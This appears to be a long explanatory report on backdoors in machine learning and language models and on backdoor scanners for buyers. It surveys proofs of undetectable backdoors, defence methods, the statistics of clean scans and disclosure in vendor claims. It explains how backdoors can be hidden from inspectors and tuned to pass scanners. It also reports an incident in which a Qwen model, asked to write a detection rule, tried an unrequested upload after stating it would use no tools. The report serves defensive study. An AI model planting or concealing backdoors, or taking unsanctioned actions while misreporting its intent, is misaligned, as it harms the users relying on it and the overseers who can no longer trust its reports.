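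### Detection as a game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank has to work out whether the company trained the model honestly or planted a backdoor. Anyone who holds the backdoor's secret key can reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals. The bank can't look for one fixed trigger, because the necessary change may differ from one application to the next.

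The measure of an inspector's success is its advantage:

advantage = |Pr(inspector flags a backdoored model) − Pr(inspector flags a clean model)|

These two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number the attacker can raise for more security, like the length of an encryption key. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every higher power of 1/n. Against an undetectable backdoor, any efficient detector would have a ROC-AUC of almost exactly 0.5.

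This standard is demanding for the attacker, whose method has to defeat every efficient inspector, including those who know everything about the method except the key. The standard also depends on what counts as a clean model. Training uses random numbers, so an honest company could have produced many different models, and the inspector has to judge whether this one is typical of them.

### When the inspector can only send queries

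If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient inspector with only API access can detect by sending inputs and reading the outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The proof uses digital signatures. A signer keeps one key private for signing messages and publishes another, which lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them forge one. In the backdoored model, a valid signature hidden in the input acts as the trigger. The bank can send any number of test applications, but it would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. The model gives the same answers as the original on applications without a valid signature.

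The bank couldn't find even a simpler trigger by trying every possibility. If the trigger is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible strings. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10³³ years.

An inspector may still be able to find a trigger when the number of candidates is huge. If the model reacted a little more strongly each time another token was right, the inspector could find the tokens one by one in at most a million tests. Some of the backdoors in Microsoft's tests did react to partial matches, because fragments of the trigger could set them off. A signature can't be found digit by digit in this way, because one wrong digit makes it as useless as a random string.

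Someone who sees several applications that trigger the signature backdoor still can't create another such application, because old signatures don't help to forge new ones. The attacker can also build the network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning by the bank would then have no effect on the backdoor or anything else in the network, which ought to make the bank suspicious.

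A bank that had the model's files still couldn't find a triggered input, but it might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

### When the inspector has the weights

For some simple networks, the same team proved a stronger result. Even an inspector with the weights, the architecture and the training data can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. Their main example is a method called random Fourier features, which produces a classifier of the form

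h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

An honest company draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company trains the same way on the same data, but its supposedly random numbers contain a hidden pattern. It can use the key to that pattern to change an input so that every term in the sum switches sign, which reverses the decision.

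The inspector can see all these numbers, but deciding whether they contain a pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve those problems, and they are the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The team proved a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common component that turns negative numbers into zero. That proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

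In this setting, the bank could demand proof that the company had run the agreed program on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would also need to supply the random numbers or check where they came from.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the result covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. An already trained model has no such distribution to compare it with. The backdoor may also be of little use to an attacker. According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a person without the key to the lattice version can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than the attacker's. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can also work out the key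 by subtraction.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result about inspectors with full access so that it covers networks trained by any method, provided the company obfuscates every model before release, including those without a backdoor. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or its customers' data.

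The proof requires a particularly strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It ensures that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have candidate methods, but these are far too slow for real models. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

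The condition about honest models matters as much as the speed. Suppliers normally publish a language model as a standard network, so an obfuscated one would stand out immediately. The inspector couldn't prove that it contained a backdoor, but could refuse any obfuscated model.

For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide a message in a prompt without changing what the prompt appears to mean. The attacker might, for example, encode the message in a pattern of spelling mistakes. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that such a method exists but do not provide one. They also leave open whether someone who sees a triggered prompt could create others.

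*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a different 2024 construction for language models. No efficient search can find its trigger, even with access to the weights, but an inspector may still be able to tell that the model has been altered. A detector that relies on trigger inversion would fail on such a model, but one that looks for unusual structure might succeed.

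### Deeper networks in 2026

Two papers from 2026 studied networks closer to the ones people use. Choudhary and colleagues extended the sparse PCA approach to already trained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues applied their approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and to transformers, the design behind most language models. Bogdanov and colleagues say that both papers address more practical cases than their own but offer weaker guarantees of undetectability.

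Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. The attacker has a secret list of changes that can be added to any input, making the input very different while hardly affecting the model's output. A system that compares pictures might then treat two different pictures as a match.

The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

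- The first layer is a table of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m outputs, and training never changes it.
- In the later layers, small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, and large changes cause large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The attacker tampers only with the random table. If the first layer compresses n inputs into m values, the best possible inspector has an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs compressed into a thousand values, that is about 3%.

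Unlimited computing power doesn't help detect the backdoor because clean models contain such lists of changes too. Finding one by exhaustive search therefore wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it. The attacker knows one without searching, but no one else can find one efficiently if lattice problems are hard.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing. Its network has 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is far too large to guarantee undetectability. They leave a precise estimate for particular networks to future work.

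They also tested single random layers, including one with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The planted change moved the output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best change that three other algorithms found moved it by 0.03. But the proof that a backdoor stays hidden from an inspector with unlimited computing power doesn't cover one this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient inspectors would still miss it, but they haven't proved this.

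The conditions also exclude many ordinary models. A classifier with ten categories has to compress its information again in the final layers, which breaks the second condition. The demonstration therefore uses a model that outputs a numerical description of each picture instead of a category.

### When defence is possible

The theorems so far are about model-level detection. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied input-level detection by a defender with full access to the model. Their game has four steps:

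1. The attacker chooses a clean model f from some class of models and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

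The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose x* together with both models, the clean and backdoored cases could look exactly alike, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If VC is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the defender is wrong about once in 10,000 games, ignoring the constant.

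The defender does this by training new models on the suspect model's answers. A small random sample of inputs probably contains none that the backdoor affects, so a model trained on the answers to that sample should behave like the clean one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority answer for the suspicious input. If that differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger. Rare backdoors are easier to defend against in this game because they are less likely to contaminate the samples.

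This defence can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under realistic computing limits, an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of models from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees, have a much faster defence. A decision tree answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender counts the questions and rejects any input that needs too many. This works because a rare backdoor tends to sit at the end of a long series. A random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a particular endpoint after 30 questions, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the chance that it needs 30 or more questions is less than one in a million.

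If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation. The proof starts with a clean model whose answers look random, and compares it with a second model that stores its answer to x* separately. The two behave identically, so no efficient test can tell them apart once they are obfuscated. The backdoored model is the same as the second one, except that its stored answer is wrong. Since the right answer looks random, the defender can't tell that it has been replaced.

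The proof shows that no defence can work for every possible model, though it uses a model whose answers look random, which no buyer would want. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to understand how such networks work.

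### What the theorems mean for products

The table compares the main proofs of undetectability.

| Proof | What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to queries | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Weights and training data | Single-layer networks with random features | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
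| Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024 | Weights | Any network, if honest suppliers also obfuscate theirs | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the attacker's benefit |

If the assumptions hold, no vendor can truthfully promise to find every backdoor in every model, even with a better scanner or a larger test set. The limit is strongest for a product that can access the model only through an API, because the 2022 theorem then applies to classifiers however they were trained.

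The theorems prove that some backdoors evade every efficient detector. Detectors can still find many others, as Microsoft's scanner and BAIT have done, and the theorems don't show that a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning is undetectable. They also don't rule out checks that use extra information. An inspector who has the original weights can compare them with the delivered ones, which the inspector in these games cannot do.

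Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that the most common way of planting a backdoor can't provide cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker trains a model on a set S of examples, each labelled according to whether it contains the trigger. To test a new input x, a defender can train a model on the same kind of examples and see whether its backdoor fires:

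h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here B is 1 if the backdoor fires and 0 if it doesn't. If the attacker's training works, h recognises triggers as accurately as the backdoored model does, so the attack is also a method for learning the trigger condition. If a condition is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model with poisoned examples either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two trigger conditions that depended on a secret key. With the easier one, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together. Both stayed at chance with the other, which was based on a hard lattice problem.

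Kaneko's proof is of limited use to a buyer because the defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including triggered ones. For one of Microsoft's fixed-reply backdoors, that could mean 1,300 triggered examples. A company might collect some after an attack, but a buyer checking an unfamiliar model has none. The proof is also about reconstructing the trigger condition, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

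No theorem guarantees that a scanner can find the backdoor in an ordinary poisoned language model, or that it can't. Buyers therefore have to rely on measured detection rates for the kinds of backdoor that concern them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if there is a way to make any backdoor harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

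A user can almost always get the right sum from a program that adds correctly except on a random 15% of inputs, where it may give any answer. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. Because u cancels out, the answer should be x + y. An attacker who had corrupted the program's answer for x and y would gain nothing, because the user never enters that pair directly. Each attempt uses the program three times and fails at most 45% of the time, so a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

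The same idea works for a model that predicts a number from n inputs, if the true relationship is approximately linear. An attacker may have corrupted the model's prediction for a set of inputs x*, so the user instead queries two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates from the answers. The user repeats this many times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas training a new model would need at least about n examples.

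Extrapolation magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee a final answer within δ. With 100 inputs (n = 100), a bank that wanted an answer within $1,000 would need a model that was usually accurate to within 50 cents. A refined version reduces this loss of accuracy considerably if the errors in the true data are random rather than malicious. For more complicated formulas, the loss of accuracy grows very quickly with the formula's degree.

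Another method produces an entire clean model. It works when a few strong patterns determine the right answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model only to identify these patterns, then measures their strength on trusted data. Any sufficiently accurate model would reveal the same patterns, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

All these guarantees depend on knowing something about the true answers and how the inputs are distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method that works for every distribution can use fewer resources than training a new model. If the right answers have no structure, queries to the suspect model are no more useful than ordinary training examples. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's correct answers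 have the simple structure these proofs require.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues includes a defence that assumes less about the task. It adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers, which cancels any backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise will be added can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. More noise would stop that backdoor, but it could make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

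## What a clean scan tells a buyer

No scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor, so a clean result can lower the chance that a model has one but can't rule it out. The size of the reduction depends on how often the scanner catches the kinds of backdoor it can detect, and on how common the other kinds are. Buyers seldom know either figure.

### Why buyers want a clean result

Many companies already run models whose training they can't inspect. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The chairmen say companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland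 Security Committee, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the chairmen put the Chinese share of downloads from the leading open-model repository at 41% over the preceding year. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised Chinese model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It says DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one model, part of a larger system, could take six months.

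Some buyers don't know which model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an outside developer recognised the original. The chairmen warn that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The fifth of the report's five main findings is that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A backdoor scanner is supposed to detect some of what those evaluations miss, though none of the five findings is that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor. Companies also face pressure to show that they have checked, and a clean scan is a convenient way to do so. When the inquiry began, the chairmen asked Airbnb whether it had done any independent security evaluation, according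 to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. Their 12 recommendations include systematic evaluation of Chinese models, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

### Ten backdoors among 10,000 models

Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. The scanner detects 88% of backdoored models, about the rate Microsoft's scanner achieved on models whose backdoor produces a fixed reply. It wrongly flags 1% of clean models, a figure assumed for the example.

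On average, the scanner flags 8.8 of the 10 backdoored models and 99.9 of the 9,990 clean ones. The company gets about 109 alarms, and about 9 are real. More than nine in ten alarms are false, even though the scanner correctly clears 99% of clean models, because clean models outnumber backdoored ones 999 to 1.

About 9,891 models pass the scan, and on average 1.2 of them have a backdoor. A model that passes therefore has a 0.012% chance of having a backdoor, compared with 0.10% before the scan. This eightfold reduction assumes that the scanner can detect every kind of backdoor in the collection.

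Now suppose that five of the ten backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, such as those triggered by a topic. The scanner flags these models no more often than clean ones. On average, it misses 0.6 of the five it can detect and 4.95 of the five it can't. The risk after a clean result is then about 0.06%, so the scan has removed less than half of the original risk.

When backdoors are rare and false alarms uncommon, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer:

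risk after a clean scan ≈ risk before × (1 − c·d)

Here c is the share of backdoors that are of a kind the scanner can detect, and d is its detection rate for those. With c = 0.5 and d = 0.88, the scan leaves 56% of the original risk. Raising d to 1 would lower that only to 50%, while raising c to 1 would lower it to 12%. A buyer comparing two products should therefore ask what kinds of backdoor each one covers before comparing their detection rates.

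The table shows how the results change under other assumptions. All the figures are averages for the same 10,000 models.

| Share of backdoors the scanner can see | Detection rate for those | False positive rate | Models flagged | Backdoored models among them | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 1% | 109 | 8.8 | 0.012% |
| Half | 88% | 1% | 104 | 4.5 | 0.056% |
| One in ten | 88% | 1% | 101 | 1.0 | 0.091% |
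| All | 74% | 1% | 107 | 7.4 | 0.026% |
| All | 95% | 1% | 109 | 9.5 | 0.005% |
| All | 88% | 21% | 2,107 | 8.8 | 0.015% |

The last row shows that false positives hardly affect what a clean result means, but somebody has to investigate each false alarm. The assumed 1% rate would be too low for known file scanners. PickleScan's rate was 6.3% in Ali and Case's main test, which would mean more than 600 false alarms in the example.

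The starting risk of one in a thousand is also an assumption. Ali and Case confirmed malicious code in about 3 in 10,000 newly uploaded models. No comparable count exists for weight backdoors, because counting them would require a detector that finds them reliably.

A buyer with a particular reason for suspicion should assume a higher probability of a backdoor before the scan. If an unknown supplier's model has a 10% chance of containing one, a clean result lowers that to about 1.3% when the scanner can detect every kind of backdoor and about 6% when it can detect half of them. Many buyers would accept a 0.06% risk after a clean result from the same scanner, but few would accept 6% for a model that handles payments.

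The risk also grows with the number of models. A company that runs 25 models, each with a 0.10% chance of a backdoor, has about a 2.5% chance that at least one is backdoored. If all 25 pass the scanner that can detect half the kinds of backdoor, that chance falls to about 1.4%. These figures hold only if the models are independent. If several come from the same base model, a backdoor in that base could affect all of them, and the scanner might miss it every time for the same reason.

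### What 41 backdoored and 13 clean models can establish

The 88% in the example comes from 41 test models, of which Microsoft's scanner caught 36. The scanner's long-run rate on similar models could be higher or lower. A standard way to estimate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of models, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 36/41 and n = 41, the interval runs from about 74% to 95%. This range matters to a buyer who cares about missed backdoors, because a scanner that detects 74% misses about one backdoored model in four, while one that detects 95% misses one in twenty.

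The test is much less informative about false alarms. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. If its false positive rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 21%. The test is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to roughly 21%. In the example, that range means anywhere from zero to about 2,100 false alarms.

A tester would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 models, which is good for this field, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

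Both ranges are too narrow because the calculations assume that the test models are independent samples of the models a buyer might encounter. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of the 41 backdoored models themselves, from only five base models. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, so some of the models differ only in the random numbers used in training. If the scanner works on one of these, it will probably work on the others with the same configuration.

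How much the range changes depends on how strongly the results are correlated, and 41 models are too few to estimate that precisely. If the 41 models contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the range would widen to about 67% to 96%. The bound on false alarms is also less reliable the more the clean models resemble one another.

This kind of correction can't account for backdoors the test left out, such as those triggered by a topic. In the formula above, the test helps estimate d but provides almost no information about c.

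### How a clean result can mislead

A buyer may read a badge as covering more than the scan did. The verification on Azure's model cards, for example, covered backdoors only in the sense of code that could harm the user's computer. A file scanner's c is zero for weight backdoors, so passing the scan doesn't change a model's risk of having one. A badge can also make a missing result look reassuring. Lan and colleagues separate a real "safe" verdict from an unsupported file, an incomplete analysis and an error, but a badge that appears whenever a scanner reports no findings looks the same in all four cases.

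Hugging Face scans uploaded files and marks a model "Safe" if it detects no issues. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the label also appeared on malicious test files that none of the platform's scanners could read. Keras, a popular AI framework, had a similar problem with a setting called "safe mode". When a user loaded a model in an older file format, Keras ignored the setting without a warning, so code hidden in the file could still run. The Keras team has since fixed this, but Google's security team conceded that "safe mode" was "maybe a poor name" and told the researchers not to rely on the setting for that level of protection.

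Procurement rules can also favor useless scanners. If suppliers only have to state on a form whether they have scanned a model for backdoors, they can answer "yes" after using any scanner, even one that never flags anything. Such a tool never delays a purchase and has no false positives, but it also detects no backdoors, so its clean results are worthless as evidence that a model has none. If lawmakers asked a company for evidence of an independent evaluation, the company could hand over such a result in good faith.

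The most damaging mistake may be to relax other precautions after a clean scan. Security teams often run an untrusted model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and tools it can reach. The expected loss from a backdoor is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A clean result from the scanner that detects half the kinds of backdoor cuts the probability to about 56% of what it was. If the team then removes the sandbox, and this makes the possible damage more than 1.8 times as great, the company is worse off than if it had kept the sandbox and never scanned. Access to a payment system or a customer database could easily increase the damage by far more than that.

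Isolation can block a model's unexpected actions even when nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes an October 2026 incident in which the AI company Cohere asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

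Many people wondered whether the attempted upload came from a backdoor. Check Point replayed it 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and Wes reports that the destination varied. A single fixed address would have been stronger evidence of a planted instruction. Cohere didn't have to settle the question to stop the upload, because the sandbox would have blocked it whether the agent was confused or sabotaged.

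Finally, the model that runs may differ from the scanned model. After a scan, a company might fine-tune the model, add an adapter, or convert the weights to a more compact number format, which changes many of them slightly. Different teams can make these changes long afterward, while the original scan result stays in the model's records.

A clean scan may not be enough even if the file hasn't changed since, because CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) showed in November that identical weights could behave normally on one kind of hardware and maliciously on another. A buyer can reduce these risks by testing the final version on the system that will run it and repeating the test after any change.

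### Do buyers trust scans too much?

No published study seems to have measured what buyers do after a clean backdoor scan, such as whether they grant a model more permissions or cancel other tests.

The closest evidence comes from *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, which surveyed 62 machine-learning practitioners. Respondents were more inclined to trust a product when its documentation used security-related names and claims, but the paper also reports serious flaws in some of the features described this way. The survey was small and concerned ways of sharing and loading models, not backdoor scanners. It also measured respondents' opinions, which may differ from what they would do at work with a security team and a budget.

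Siddiq and colleagues suggest that a platform's reputation and a model's download count may lead users to overlook warnings or switch off protections for convenience. This is plausible, but it comes from their description of how users and platforms depend on one another, not from a measurement.

False alarms could also make buyers trust the scanner's warnings too little. In the example, a reviewer would investigate about 12 flagged models for each real backdoor and might start to dismiss the alarms. The company could still trust clean scans too much. Researchers could test this by giving security teams the same model with different scan results and comparing the permissions they allow.

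### The case for scanning

The same example also shows why scanning is useful. About one in twelve of the 109 flagged models has a backdoor, compared with one in a thousand of all the models scanned. A company that could never study 10,000 models closely could study these 109, and would probably find most of the backdoors of the kinds its scanner can detect.

Checking the flagged models with a second scanner makes the list much shorter. If the second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both would flag about 8 of the 10 backdoored models and only one clean model. Real scanners share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Using two different methods, such as a search for the trigger followed by a comparison with the base model, would help most.

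Whether this is affordable depends mainly on the false positive rate. Suppose a scan costs $1 per model and reviewing each alarm costs $200. With a false positive rate of 1%, the company would pay about $32,000, or $3,600 for each backdoor it finds. At 21%, it would pay about $49,000 per backdoor. These prices are invented, and a thorough search for a trigger in a large language model could cost far more than $1. But a repository needs to scan each version only once, so it can spread that cost over everyone who downloads the model.

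Scanning is most clearly worthwhile against malicious code. PickleScan is free, and it caught nearly all the malicious files in Ali and Case's main test and more than half of those they found on Hugging Face. It is worth running for this protection even though it can't find backdoors in a model's weights.

Scanners also make attacks harder. Instead of using the simplest method and uploading the result, an attacker has to work out which scanner a buyer uses and hide the backdoor from it. Hiding a backdoor can weaken it, as happened when Ge and colleagues trained models to avoid EntropyScan. The weakening in that test was modest, so the added difficulty may deter a casual attacker more than a government. Attackers can also run a public scanner on their own models and adjust them until they pass, but a buyer can make this harder by using a second, undisclosed method.

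Microsoft recommends its scanner only as one part of a wider defence. A buyer who follows that advice can scan every model and still limit each one to the access its task requires.

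## What an honest detection claim would disclose

A buyer can judge how much to trust a clean scan only if the vendor states which backdoors the scanner can find and how often it finds them. None of the product vendors compared earlier is known to publish this information, which would fit on one page. Microsoft has published most of it for its research scanner, so it is reasonable to ask for.

### What belongs on the page

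A file scanner can work as designed and still pass a poisoned model, so a vendor's detection claim should state which kinds of backdoor the scanner looks for, what access it needs, and which types and sizes of model the vendor tested it on. TrojAI's detectors often did badly when the task changed, so a good result on small image classifiers is little evidence that a scanner will work on a large language model.

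The results should include the number of backdoored and clean models, along with the detection rate and the false positive rate, each with a plausible range. Publishing the counts lets readers check the arithmetic. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, report a miss rate of about 0.11 for their scanner, but five misses in 41 models is 0.12.

The choice of clean models matters as much as their number. If a vendor makes its backdoored models by fine-tuning and uses untouched originals as the clean ones, a scanner that flags every fine-tuned model would get a perfect score, then raise a false alarm on almost every customised model a buyer downloaded. The page should therefore state whether the clean models included some fine-tuned on harmless data.

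An honest detection claim should also state whether anyone tested the scanner against an attacker who knew how it worked, as Ge and colleagues did with EntropyScan. It should say who ran the test and whether the models were new to the scanner, because many TrojAI detectors worked well only on models from the round they were built for. Finally, it should list the backdoors the scanner is known to miss and explain what "no finding" means, including what the scanner reports when it can't read a file.

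### The page for Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft listed the scanner's limitations when it announced the tool in February 2026, and Bullwinkel and colleagues reported the test results. Neither gave ranges for the error rates, so the table adds 95% ranges, using the Wilson formula for detection rates and an upper limit for false positives.

| Item | Entry for Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|
| Kinds of backdoor | Weight backdoors with a fixed trigger; works best when the payload is a fixed reply |
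| Access needed | Model files |
| Models tested | GPT-like language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters; for vulnerable code, only two base models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion |
| Size of test | 47 backdoored models (41 with a fixed reply, 6 with vulnerable code) and 13 clean ones |
| Detection rate | Fixed reply: 36 of 41, or 88% (range 74% to 95%). Vulnerable code: 5 of 6, or 83% (range 44% to 97%) |
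| False positive rate | Fixed reply: 0 of 13 (could be as high as 21%). Vulnerable code: **blank** |
| Clean fine-tuned models | **Blank** |
| Attacker who knew the method | Not tested |
| Who ran the test | Microsoft, which made 45 of the 47 backdoored models |
| Test models new to the scanner | **Blank** |
| Known misses | Five fixed-reply models and one vulnerable-code model; may miss triggers that identify a model's owner, and payloads that vary |
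| Meaning of "no finding" | **Blank**, apart from advice to use the scanner as one part of a wider defence |

Microsoft says it tested open-source models in their clean form and again after adding backdoors, which suggests that the clean models were mostly originals, not copies with harmless fine-tuning. The scanner doesn't flag a model for fine-tuning alone, because a candidate trigger has to change the model's answers a great deal. But some harmless models might also contain phrases that do this. For example, a company could train a customer-service model to give the same legal notice whenever a prompt contains a certain product code, and the scanner might report the code as a trigger.

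The entry about new models is blank because the researchers seem to have tested the scanner partly on models they had already studied. They used three model families, Gemma 3, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1, to work out how backdoored models behave. The 12 Phi-4-mini models in their experiment on leaked training data match the 12 in the final test, including the training methods and random seeds. The scanner caught 27 of 30 fixed-reply models (90%) in these three families and 9 of 11 (82%) in the others. These samples are too small to show a real difference, but a test on models from another team would be more convincing.

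Haselhorst and colleagues independently tested one part of the method, the assumption that a backdoored model will leak its trigger, and found that the assumption failed on their Harry Potter model. An honest claim would list this result under known misses and note that they tried only one of the scanner's 510 decoding settings.

Microsoft could fill in the last entry without new research. For a fixed-reply scan, the entry might read: "The scanner tried the ten most suspicious strings it found in text from this model, and none made the model's answers nearly the same as each other. The model may still have a backdoor with a different trigger or payload."

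### One marketing sentence, rewritten

In November 2026, Palo Alto Networks said its product looks for "malicious code, backdoors, unsafe formats, insecure dependencies and license issues" in models. Going by the company's own documentation, an accurate version would be:

> This tool checks model files for malicious code, unsafe formats, insecure dependencies and license issues, and checks ONNX and TensorFlow files for architectural backdoors. It does not check for backdoors that a model learned in training.

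This is longer, but still short enough for a product page, and it credits Palo Alto with a check that many file scanners lack. It makes no claim about accuracy. If the company wants to write "detects" instead of "looks for", it should add the detection rate and the false positive rate.

### Evolv and Workado

Vendors have little commercial reason to advertise what their scanners miss. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive marketing and has already brought cases about other kinds of detector.

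In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of falsely advertising that its walk-through security scanners, used by more than 800 schools, would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A scanner that checks AI models for backdoors has the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms.

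In a second charge, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design an outside test of its scanners and had worked with the testers to remove unfavourable findings. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv had promoted the resulting report as the work of a "fully independent third party". NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report but withheld a 52-page version, in which the scanner detected only 58% of knives.

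A federal judge signed the settlement on December 5, 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence, including claims implied by a product's name. Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), Evolv disputed the allegations, admitted no wrongdoing and pointed out that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology.

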